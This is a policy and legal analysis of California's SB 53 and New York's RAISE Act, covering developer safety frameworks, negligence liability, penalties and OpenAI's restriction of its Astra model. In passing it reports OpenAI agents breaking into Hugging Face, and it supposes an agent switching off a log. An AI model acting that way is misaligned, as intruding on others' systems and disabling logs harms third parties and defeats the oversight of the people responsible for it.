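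The number of attempts allowed also has a large effect on the measured success rate. Suppose a model from Fenwick AI, the invented company, solves a certain hacking challenge on one try in five. Its expected success rate is 20% with one attempt, but about 89% if Fenwick allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The second figure is often more relevant because many real attackers can try again after a failure. However, Fenwick could truthfully report either figure, and the acts do not require it to state how many attempts it allowed.

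A system card matters even when outsiders can't verify its claims, because anyone can see when one is missing, without technical skill or access to the company. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without one, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. If a large frontier developer did the same today and published no other transparency report, it would violate SB 53 on the day of the release.

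### What the companies' testing left out

The institute's Risk Assessment grades cover the testing behind these documents more broadly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had documented procedures for dangerous-capability tests, arrangements with outside testers and rewards for people who report weaknesses, though Google DeepMind's model cards were somewhat less detailed. xAI's testing had what one reviewer called "gaping holes", including no data on whether its models could speed up AI research.

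Even the leaders shared three gaps. First, for the flagship models the institute examined, no company had run a trial comparing people who had a model's help with people who did not. The month-long trial with novices that Fenwick promised would therefore have gone beyond what any of the nine real companies did for those models. Such trials are slow and expensive, and a company may think it can infer the answer from cheaper tests or from an earlier model, which the acts allow.

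The second gap was independent review, as almost no company let outsiders check the quality of its evaluations. Some companies paid the outside testers they did use, and others disclosed little about how free those testers were to publish. A transparency report can satisfy the law by naming an outside firm and describing its role, but readers also need to know whether the firm was paid and how freely it could publish to judge how much weight to give its involvement.

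The third was testing before internal use. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when its external tests took place relative to its own use of a model, and it said it had completed those tests "after some period of broad internal use". A risk present from the first day of internal use could therefore have gone without outside examination until later. The required summary of third-party involvement need not mention this timing, though New York's requirement for a detailed framework might lead companies to disclose it.

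The institute could not verify most of this evidence. It relied on public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered, and it says it had to assume that official reports were truthful. Its grades are informed opinions about what companies disclosed.

### Low scores and compliance

A company can score 20% in SaferAI's assessment and still comply fully with both acts, because many of the criteria concern practices that neither state requires, such as appointing an executive risk officer or stating an acceptable probability of disaster. Other criteria concern risks outside the statutes. For example, SaferAI gives credit for covering harmful manipulation, but METR's guide to the new rules shows that the European code of practice includes that risk and SB 53 does not.

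Vague language also affects a score and a legal case differently. If Fenwick changed "we will commission outside tests" to "we may commission outside tests", SaferAI would lower Fenwick's score, but the attorney general would have less to enforce because Fenwick could skip the tests and still comply.

The clause on "industry-consensus best practices" also doesn't make SaferAI's checklist legally binding. The combined score of 54% includes many practices that only one company has adopted. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the leading five. NVIDIA's commitment to regular safety drills, for instance, may be an excellent idea, but one company's practice isn't an industry consensus.

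Investigators can use a low score to decide which part of a company's framework to read first. In 2025 SaferAI gave xAI zero for security measures because the company said little more than that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". The acts require a framework to describe how the developer secures its unreleased model weights. If a company relied on that sentence alone today, California could argue that it contained no protocol, and New York would have a strong case that it did not describe the company's security "in detail". xAI has updated its framework since SaferAI's study, so the old score doesn't show whether it complies now.

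A framework can also earn high marks and still lead to a poor assessment. Suppose Fenwick publishes a forty-page framework that defines a biological threshold, specifies a 200-question virology exam and a pass mark, names the staff who run it and requires a safety board to review the result. Fenwick follows every step and summarizes the exam accurately in its system card. It would probably meet both states' requirements and score well on several of SaferAI's criteria. But if the model is dangerous because it can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and tell a novice what went wrong, a written exam could miss that ability completely.

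## Could negligence law require more care than the statutes do?

Negligence law can require more care than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because courts decide how careful a developer should have been and need not accept the developer's own standard. But it applies only after someone has been hurt, and it works worst for the very large harms the two acts address. The closest precedents are cases about tugboats, surgical clamps and an opera house, as no court is known to have applied negligence law to an assessment of catastrophic risk.

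### What the acts leave in place

Section 5(c) of *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) makes the act's duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, so obeying the act does not relieve a developer of its other duties. The act also does "not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Section 1424 of the RAISE Act, in *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), is almost identical. A developer that follows a weak framework therefore has a good defense if the attorney general sues under the act, but not necessarily if someone injured by its model sues for negligence.

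Lawmakers could have given developers immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosures, a "carrot" approach described in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025). SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead require disclosures without granting immunity.

The RAISE Act provides that nothing in it creates a private right of action "associated with violations of this article", so a victim cannot sue under it. SB 53 has no such provision, though only the attorney general can recover its penalty. In either state, the victim would bring an ordinary negligence claim, which doesn't depend on these acts and covers more cases than they do. One injured person is enough, the harm need not be of a listed kind, and the developer can be of any size.

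The RAISE Act preserves the defense that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. A developer might argue that "factor" includes its model's own unpredictable behavior, though the clause does not make that a good argument. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) notes that a 2025 California law prohibits defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense.

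### What a victim has to prove

A plaintiff in a negligence case must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused the injury. The duty normally covers foreseeable injury to people and property. It covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so a cyberattack that cost businesses money without damaging their property might fall outside it.

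Breach is usually a question for the jury. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted in the defendant's situation. They can consider how well a company tested its product. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges in a 2025 suit that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of a chatbot model into one week. OpenAI says its testing was thorough. SB 53 has no provision under which the state could directly argue that a company's testing was inadequate.

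### When nobody else runs the test either

Suppose Fenwick AI tests a new model with a written virology exam, the only test its framework promised, but not with a month-long laboratory trial of novices. A criminal then uses the model to make a pathogen, and the people who fall ill sue Fenwick. The company replies that its competitors don't run such trials either, which matches what the Future of Life Institute found at real companies.

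The best-known answer to this defense is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Two tugs lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed a forecast that would have led them to seek shelter. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

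Federal maritime law governed that case, but both states have similar rules. In *Leonard v. Watsonville Community Hospital* (1956), the California Supreme Court held that a local custom of not counting surgical instruments did not excuse leaving a clamp inside a patient. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant was injured by a shower door made of ordinary glass. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held that a jury could consider evidence that landlords commonly installed safety glass, but also had to decide whether that custom was a reasonable standard.

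Fenwick's defense would therefore be relevant but not conclusive. It would still be stronger than the tug owner's, because a radio was cheap and reliable, while a trial with novices takes a month and its results can be hard to interpret.

Complying with a statute doesn't prove reasonable care either. A federal law required some ships to carry radio transmitters so that they could call for help, and Hand held that it had no bearing on whether tugs needed receivers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability.

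### When a company breaks its own rule

Suppose Fenwick did promise the trial in its framework, then skipped it. In California, the plaintiffs could show the jury the framework. The state's supreme court held in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car, that an employer's safety rules are evidence of what due care requires. The reasoning is that an organization's own rule suggests the precaution is practical. The jury can still decide that the rule required more than reasonable care.

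New York law is less favorable to plaintiffs. Its courts also accept that a company's rule can indicate how much care was due, as in *Danbois v. New York Central Railroad*, but they exclude rules that require more than reasonable care. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), an unsteady man returning to his seat in the dark fell onto another audience member and injured her. The opera house's guidelines directed ushers to escort people by flashlight when the lights were low. The New York Court of Appeals held that the guidelines exceeded ordinary care and could not be a basis for liability.

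Fenwick would make the same argument about its trial, and it would help that no competitor ran one. If the judge agreed, the jury might never hear about the promise. The New York Appellate Digest's *Allowing in Evidence Internal Rules Which Imposed a Higher Standard of Care* reports a case, apparently about a subway train, in which an appeals court ordered a new trial on liability because jurors had seen such rules.

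There may be an exception for people who relied on the rule. At an earlier stage of *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera*, the New York Appellate Division excluded stricter internal rules "at least where there is no showing of detrimental reliance". Anyone can read a framework, whereas the public cannot normally read an usher's manual, so a laboratory that chose Fenwick's model because of the promised trial might be able to use the exception, although a stranger who caught the disease almost certainly could not.

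### When the broken rule is also a statute

The acts may offer a way around *Gilson*. If Fenwick skips a trial promised in its framework, it breaks the framework and therefore violates the statute. Courts treat a statutory violation much more seriously than a departure from a staff manual.

Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it violated a statute and the violation caused the injury. The injury must also be of a kind the statute was designed to prevent, and the victim must belong to the group it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. In *Elsner v. Uveges* (2004), the California Supreme Court let a roofer hurt in a scaffold collapse use workplace safety rules this way in his suit against a general contractor.

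New York's rule is stricter still. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), the Court of Appeals held that driving a buggy at night without the lights a statute required was negligence in itself, unless the driver had an excuse. The court limited the rule in *Elliott v. City of New York* (2001) to state statutes that impose a specific duty. Violating a local ordinance is only some evidence of negligence.

Fenwick would argue that SB 53 and the RAISE Act exist to inform the public, not to prevent epidemics. The plaintiffs could respond that both legislatures' findings also mention "protection of the public", and that the acts define catastrophic risk by deaths and injuries. That response is fairly strong after a disaster but weak in a case about a single injury, which is far below the statutory threshold.

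In New York, Fenwick could also argue that its own framework, not the legislature, created the specific duty to run a trial, and that the bar on private actions suggests lawmakers did not want victims enforcing the act indirectly. The plaintiffs would cite section 1424, which preserves existing remedies, including negligence. A New York court would probably let the jury consider the violation but not treat it as conclusive proof of negligence. California's presumption looks easier to obtain. Neither rule helps the plaintiffs if the framework promised only the exam, because then Fenwick committed no violation.

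### Putting a price on a test

In that case the plaintiffs would have to persuade the jury that a careful company would have run the trial anyway. Hand suggested a way to think about such questions in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. Nearby tugs could have saved it if anyone aboard had noticed the leak, but its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

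B < P × L.

For a test, P has to be the reduction in risk that the test would bring about. Suppose the trial would cost Fenwick $5 million, including the delay and the expected cost of any new safeguards. Without it, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will enable an attack causing $20 billion in harm. If the model is dangerous, the trial has a 50% chance of revealing it, and the safeguards Fenwick would then add would prevent 80% of such attacks. The trial therefore removes 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the risk, and its expected benefit is

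0.4 × 0.001 × $20 billion = $8 million.

This exceeds $5 million, so skipping the trial was negligent. But if the original risk was 1 in 10,000, the benefit falls to $800,000 and Fenwick was right to skip it. The break-even risk is about 1 in 1,600.

Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. Insurers can count barge accidents, but no AI-enabled attack on this scale has occurred, and each new model differs from the ones before it. The size of the loss is almost as uncertain, since an outbreak might kill fifty people or millions. The skipped trial would have been one of the best ways to estimate the probability. None of the frameworks that SaferAI scored includes a figure either.

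Hand's formula is still useful for comparing tests. If a test costs $50,000 and would catch most of what the trial would, omitting it is very hard to defend at any plausible probability of harm. Jurors don't need to calculate anything, because under California's instruction they decide only whether the defendant acted as a reasonably careful person would.

### Do published frameworks raise the standard or lower it?

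Frameworks make it much easier to find out what careful competitors do. If three of Fenwick's rivals promised laboratory trials, an expert witness could read those promises to the jury, and Fenwick would begin to look like the tugs without radios. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can therefore argue internally for matching or exceeding best practice, since doing so offers some protection in court.

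The same documents could help the defense. If every framework promised only a written exam, Fenwick could argue that the exam was the industry's custom. It could also quote the legislative findings, which describe the use of frameworks as "an industry best practice". Because so few companies write frameworks, courts could come to treat their cautious promises as the industry's custom. California's rule on internal policies gives companies more reason to be cautious, because an ambitious promise can become evidence against the company that made it.

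Frameworks are more likely to raise the standard of care for precautions that at least one leading developer has adopted. There are many such precautions, which is why SaferAI's combination of the best provisions scored well above any single company. For precautions that nobody has adopted, such as a numerical limit on acceptable risk, the frameworks mostly help defendants.

Liability can also discourage companies from assessing risks. Ramakrishnan argues that test records can help plaintiffs prove causation and show that a company knew of a danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. A company can avoid creating this evidence by not running the test. But good records can also prove that a company was careful, which gives it a reason to test. The acts reduce the incentive to skip tests only where a developer has already promised to run them.

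### Would the test have changed anything?

Causation is probably the plaintiffs' hardest problem. Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) observes that scholars of AI liability have largely avoided it. Victims first have to connect the attack to a particular model. A company that runs the model on its own servers may have logs, but if it released the weights for anyone to download, there may be no record. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved.

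The plaintiffs must then show that the missing test would have prevented their injuries. Ramakrishnan reports that Gabriel Weil, another law professor, considers this a serious obstacle to holding AI developers liable. The tug case had good evidence of causation. Four other tows took shelter that day, at least some of them after receiving an earlier, milder forecast. One of the two captains testified that he would have taken shelter too if he had heard the later forecast.

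Fenwick's framework might provide similar evidence. If Fenwick had promised in it to add safeguards whenever a model doubled novices' success rate, the plaintiffs could use that promise to show what Fenwick would have done after a bad result. To show that the result would have been bad, they could have an expert run the trial on the same model, provided Fenwick had kept a copy.

Weil prefers strict liability, which would make developers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil criticizes current law for requiring provable negligence. Weil also argues that negligence law cannot address dangerous behavior that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too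 harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger on that point, but it would still be hard to prove what a missing test would have changed.

### Misuse by someone else

Fenwick would also blame the criminal. Courts increasingly ask whether the misuse was foreseeable, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, and developers' own warnings about misuse make it hard for them to deny that it was. A framework with a threshold for biological weapons would give a plaintiff a very clear example of such a warning.

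Foreseeability may not be enough, though. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals refused to hold gun makers liable in negligence for shootings with illegally obtained handguns. In *Gilson*, the court repeated its reluctance to hold defendants liable for other people's conduct, especially where liability could be limitless. Unless Fenwick has released its model's weights, it has more control over its product than a gun maker, because it can monitor users and cut them off.

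California starts from a broader duty of care but makes exceptions. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the state's supreme court held that employers owed no duty to prevent workers from infecting their households with COVID-19. The infections were foreseeable, but the court feared the consequences of so much liability. An AI developer sued over an epidemic could make the same argument against owing a duty.

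### Harm too large to pay for

A company cannot pay more than it owns, so once the harm exceeds its assets, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with a hypothetical developer that has $5 billion in assets, might cause $200 billion in harm, and can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns of the table below follow from those figures.

| Program | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to everyone | Company's expected loss if liable |
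|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Moving from the advanced program to the comprehensive one costs $150 million and prevents $800 million in expected harm, so Hand's test requires it. But under strict liability, a company that cared only about money would choose the basic program, because the program's cost and the company's expected loss total $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced program and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

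Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives, because a careful company can escape liability altogether. If a court would accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the company would upgrade, because it would pay $50 million instead of $60 million. If the court required the comprehensive program, as Hand's test implies, the company would still save $140 million by keeping the basic program and risking bankruptcy. On these numbers, negligence law would lead the company to adopt the advanced program at best, unless something else, such as fear for its reputation, pushed it further.

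Ramakrishnan accepts that the problem remains severe under either rule. In 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. In the 2026 article, Ramakrishnan instead calls for laws that require developers to investigate their risks, and for independent parties with the legal power to check, before anyone is hurt, that developers do so diligently.

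## Do the laws reward thoroughness or only disclosure?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly reward disclosure. Neither law rewards a developer for assessing its models more thoroughly, and a developer that promises extra tests in its framework can face a penalty for skipping them. Thoroughness benefits a developer mainly through the responses of customers, investors, employees, critics and others.

### Two developers that skip the same tests

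Suppose developer A promises in its framework to run three tests before every release: a virology exam, a laboratory trial with novices and a series of simulated network attacks. Developer B promises "appropriate testing for catastrophic risks" in its framework. Both fall behind schedule and release a new model without testing it. Both admit this in their transparency reports, so neither has lied.

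A has clearly broken its framework. B can argue that its new model was so similar to the old one that no further testing was appropriate, and the attorney general would have to refute this without a statutory definition of "appropriate". *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), a study of laws that require companies to plan, describes the same problem in rules on toxic chemicals. The company and the inspector may both be unsure what an "appropriate" procedure is, and some inspectors may resolve the doubt in the company's favor.

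B still runs some legal risk. A one-sentence promise may be too thin to count as a protocol, especially in New York, and if the new model is far more capable than the last one, "appropriate testing" can hardly mean no testing. B can solve both problems with little effort by describing in detail a short virology exam and a few equally short tests for the other risks, and then running them.

If A ran only those same short tests, it would break its promises to run the trial and the simulated attacks. The two companies would have done identical work, but only A would face a penalty, because it had promised more. A can avoid the penalty by keeping its promises or by lawfully deleting them, and deleting them is much cheaper.

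### How much could the violations cost?

If a court counts each of A's skipped tests as a separate violation, the maximum penalty is $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. The table compares those sums with the revenue of a developer just over the threshold and one that takes in $13 billion a year, roughly what OpenAI earned in 2025 according to press reports.

| Annual revenue | California's maximum, $3 million | New York's maximum, $7 million |
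|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.6%, or about two days' revenue | 1.4%, or about five days' revenue |
| $13 billion | 0.02%, or about two hours' revenue | 0.05%, or just under five hours' revenue |

It is more useful to compare the penalties with the cost of the tests. The trial in the negligence example cost $5 million, including the delay. Skipping it would be one violation in each state, so a first-time offender would pay at most $2 million. A company that cared only about penalties would skip the trial even if it were certain to be caught. But it would run a $50,000 exam if skipping it carried more than a 1-in-40 chance of having to pay the $2 million. The penalties are therefore large enough to enforce promises to run cheap tests, but not expensive ones.

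Lawmakers considered much larger sums. The original RAISE Act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, which would have made A's maximum $70 million. SB 1047 set penalties for the most harmful violations as a share of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, starting at 10%. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more, so a company with $13 billion in revenue could be fined up to $390 million.

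### Reasons to assess less

The duty to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risks can discourage thorough assessments. Arnold and Llerena argue that if a company has to report only when it assesses a risk, and no rule sets a minimum for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip assessments or make them less rigorous. Suppose A's engineers notice that one of its agents has switched off a log. If they write up what this means for catastrophic risk, A must include the result in its next summary, but if they treat it as a software bug and fix it, A probably has nothing to report.

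Coglianese and Lazer show with a small calculation how a company can become better off not looking. Imagine a company that could study its own operations. It sees a 10% chance that the study will reveal a change worth $1 million to the company, so the study is worth $100,000 on average, and the company will carry it out if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that the study will reveal a change that helps only the public, and that the regulator will then force the company to spend $2 million on it. The expected value becomes

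0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000.

The company would now avoid even a free study. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a rule that only requires companies to carry out whatever plans they make can discourage planning and lead companies to hide costly findings from the regulator.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require more than disclosure, because every large developer must have protocols for assessing catastrophic risk. But the developer decides how thorough the assessment is and what follows from a bad result. For example, a developer's framework might promise to delay a release if a trial shows that the model doubles novices' success rate. Running the trial could then cost the developer several months of sales. It could protect itself by choosing an easier test or promising a milder response. When a regulator cannot evaluate the planning itself, Coglianese and Lazer expect companies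 to write the plans that cost them least.

The reporting duty probably deters thorough assessment less than the other consequences of a bad result do. The internal-use summaries are short and confidential, and neither act penalizes a developer for reporting that its model is dangerous. Developers have more to lose from the delays and safeguards that a bad result can trigger, and from lawsuits that use the result as evidence.

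Developers also have commercial reasons to find out what their models can do. A company that sells a coding assistant will measure its programming skill anyway, and many of the same tasks reveal skill at hacking. But a trial of whether a model helps people grow pathogens has no commercial use. The incentive to assess less is therefore likely to be strongest for tests of this kind, which include some of those that matter most for catastrophic risk.

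According to Arnold and Llerena, METR and similar organizations argue that periodic reporting removes the temptation to rush an assessment before a release. The internal-use summary is periodic, but the transparency report is due by the day of release, when the pressure to finish quickly is greatest.

### Pressures in the other direction

The two laws create pressure most directly through public comparison. Anyone can compare A's framework with B's and see that B has promised almost nothing, and reviewers such as SaferAI mark down such vague wording. But they could not tell whether A's trial was well designed, so publicity rewards specific promises more reliably than good tests.

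Customers and investors may care as well. Brookings, a Washington think tank, suggests that even start-ups may find it worthwhile to produce transparency reports and risk assessments as these become normal expectations in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions. This is a prediction, but there is some evidence from factories that pressure from customers can work. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, by Coglianese and Nash, describes a survey of 3,200 manufacturing plants, some of which had customers that required them to adopt an environmental management system. Managers at those plants reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than managers at plants without a system, but there was no significant difference in other areas. The managers were assessing their own plants, so they may have overstated even these gains.

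A customer's interests also differ from the public's. A bank that buys access to a model wants to know whether it will leak account data, but if the model helps someone start an epidemic, nearly all the victims will have no connection to the bank. Investors in the developer have more at stake in a disaster, because it could destroy the company, but they also lose money when a release is delayed.

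A specific promise also helps employees who notice a skipped test. A tester at company A can report that it broke its promise, while one at company B would have to argue that the testing was inappropriate or that the model was dangerous.

The ban on false statements comes closest to rewarding thoroughness, because a developer that has looked for a risk can more safely say the risk is low. But a developer can also comply by claiming less, for example by stating that it did not assess biological risk for a release. That disclosure is useful to the public but leaves the risk unexamined.

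### Why did OpenAI restrict its work on Astra?

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced restrictions on Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company had concluded the night before, after several days of evaluations, that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability. At that level, its Preparedness Framework requires a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

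OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that monitoring, one of the new safeguards, added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covered. The company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August, as *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach the Critical level. It planned to release the model but at first restrict its most advanced hacking skills to a small group of testers.

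SB 53 probably had little to do with this. All three announcements refer to the Preparedness Framework, and none mentions a law. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise described the slowdown as required by the framework, and Fortune (2026) called the framework an internal policy. OpenAI first published it in December 2023, almost two years before SB 53 became law. The separate document OpenAI wrote for SB 53 has no automatic halt for a model like Astra. New York's act was not yet in force, and a single violation in California would have cost at most $1 million.

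However, a company's silence about a law is weak evidence that the law had no effect. OpenAI could not be certain that SB 53 did not cover the Preparedness Framework. It could also have been accused of misleading the public if it had ignored the halt while still presenting the framework as its policy. These risks may have made the decision a little easier, but it is hard to believe that they were decisive.

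The break-in at Hugging Face explains OpenAI's decision to restrict Astra much better than the law does. In early July, OpenAI let the evaluations resume after its agents had caused an internal incident. A month later, it restricted Astra, which had not attacked anyone. The law had not changed between the two decisions, but OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and the break-in had become public.

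Politicians added to the pressure. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, reported that many members of Congress had written to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asking for information about the breaches. Senator Bernie Sanders had called on them and Meta's chief executive to pause development, and two representatives had introduced a bill to require a way of shutting AI systems down. On 4 August, three days before OpenAI's announcement, the White House had briefed AI companies on a voluntary scheme in which the government would test models' hacking skills before release.

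The comparison between July and August is imperfect, because Astra was a more capable model and the Preparedness Framework had a specific rule for the Critical level. That rule may have mattered as much as the accident. OpenAI had written years earlier that such a finding would have consequences, so its staff and critics knew what to expect. If it had promised only "appropriate" precautions, as B did, it could have continued with fewer restrictions and claimed to have kept its word. A specific promise can evidently influence a company even when the law probably doesn't enforce it, at least while the public is watching closely.

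### What happened under older planning laws

Governments required companies to write their own safety plans long before SB 53. Coglianese and Lazer call this approach management-based regulation and argue that it suits industries where harm is hard to measure and where companies differ widely or change their technology quickly. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. It has only a few developers, but their models change every few months, and regulators cannot measure the harm from a catastrophe that has not happened.

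| | Must the company plan? | Must it follow the plan? | Is the plan public? | Who checks routinely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US food safety rules of the 1990s | Yes | Yes | No | Government inspectors |
| Massachusetts toxics law | Yes | No | No | A state-authorized planner |
| California supply-chain law of 2010 | No | No | Only a description of the company's efforts | Nobody |
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody |

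The food rules required processors to identify where contamination could occur, set limits for each point and keep records. The early results were poor. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors once a year, and in about half of those inspections the product line the agency had chosen to inspect was not running. Three years after the rules took effect, more than half of fish processors still had plans that did not comply. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices estimated that reviewing all the plans would take up to five more years.

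Coglianese and Lazer took these figures from government audits of the first few years. The audits do not show how much illness the rules prevented, but they do show that regulators can have access to plans and too few experts to assess them. The problem is smaller in California, where a few specialists could closely study the handful of frameworks in a month. However, SB 53 gives those specialists no power to reject a weak plan.

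Massachusetts took a gentler approach, requiring heavy users of toxic chemicals to look for ways to use less but not to adopt the ones they found. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This suggests that companies sometimes overlook improvements until someone makes them look. But the 80% includes facilities that carried out only a few of their projects, and using fewer chemicals often saves a factory money.

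The strongest evidence comes from Bennear (2007), *Are management-based regulations effective?*. In the 1990s, 14 states adopted planning laws of this kind for toxic chemicals. Bennear used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants nationwide to compare plants that had to plan with plants that didn't. Those under planning laws cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, summarizing an earlier presentation of this research, put the difference from similar facilities at nearly 60,000 pounds.

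A second study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, compared states that adopted pollution-prevention programs at different times and also found strong evidence that such programs can affect releases. It points to a weakness in both studies, which is that plants report their own releases. Closer monitoring can raise or lower the reported figures depending on whether regulators can check them, so some of the improvement that Bennear measured could reflect changes in reporting.

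SB 53 is stricter than these state laws in one respect: it requires a developer to follow its framework as well as write it. But a factory can weigh the chemicals it releases and see the savings on its next invoice, while a developer that prevents a catastrophe sees no such result. Bennear's results are good evidence that compulsory planning leads companies to find cheap improvements, which in an AI company might include better logs or tighter access to model weights. They are much weaker evidence that compulsory planning would lead a developer to run a $5 million trial.

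Coglianese and Nash are cautious even about the environmental record, where they found that the effects of such strategies, including voluntary ones, ranged from clearly positive to nonexistent. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined one voluntary federal program and reduced their environmental impact, but many of the improvements had happened before the program began. SB 53 could easily be credited for earlier work in the same way, because several leading developers had frameworks before the law required them.

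### The supply-chain law

The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 is closer to pure disclosure. It requires retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have more than $100 million in worldwide receipts to disclose what they do about slavery and human trafficking among their suppliers. Each company must state "to what extent, if any," it carries out five activities, such as auditing suppliers and training staff. A company that does none of them can comply by saying so. The attorney general can seek a court order under the act but not a fine.

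*Mandated Social Disclosure* (Birkey et al., 2018) examined how 105 retail companies responded to the California Transparency in Supply Chains Act. Most published a statement, but the statements tended to contain little, and the researchers judged the response more symbolic than substantive. Share prices fell when the law passed, and fell further for companies with riskier supply chains. Investors evidently expected the law to cost these companies money, but the fall in share prices doesn't show whether the law helped any workers.

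*The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* (She, 2022), a later study, was more encouraging. It compared companies covered by the law with companies that weren't, and found that the covered companies increased their checks on suppliers and that their suppliers' human rights record improved. The two studies are compatible, since a company can publish a bland statement and still check its suppliers more carefully, perhaps because it expects activists to read its next statement. But companies choose where to sell and were already under different pressures, so some of the difference between the two groups may have other causes.

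If a law this weak changed behavior, SB 53 might well do more, since it makes developers keep their promises and allows penalties. But journalists and campaigners cannot walk into an AI laboratory and watch a test, whereas they can visit a factory and interview its workers, which puts a company at risk of exposure if it doesn't follow the good practices it discloses.

### Is transparency enough for now?

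Supporters of starting with transparency argue that nobody yet knows what a good minimum standard would be. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, also argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Ziosi and colleagues call the choice an "evidence dilemma", because lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting leaves society exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, though Ziosi and colleagues, who defend it, also write that it should not be the final step.

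OpenAI goes further in its blueprint for federal legislation, treating the California, New York and Illinois laws as an emerging consensus that Congress should adopt nationally. OpenAI has an interest in a single national law, but the three laws do share most of their requirements.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in November 2025 that SB 53 was a good first step but would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. It mainly objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so in ARI's view the state may catch only fairly egregious violations. The record so far supports this, since the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute began with a watchdog group and California's investigation of OpenAI followed a publicized break-in.

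ARI also objects that SB 53 sets no standard for the commitments themselves, and claims that a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. This is an exaggeration, because a framework must contain protocols to assess, manage and mitigate those risks. But a company could come close to doing nothing by using short, undemanding tests like B's. ARI preferred the original RAISE Act, which banned unreasonably risky releases. New York repealed that ban four months later.

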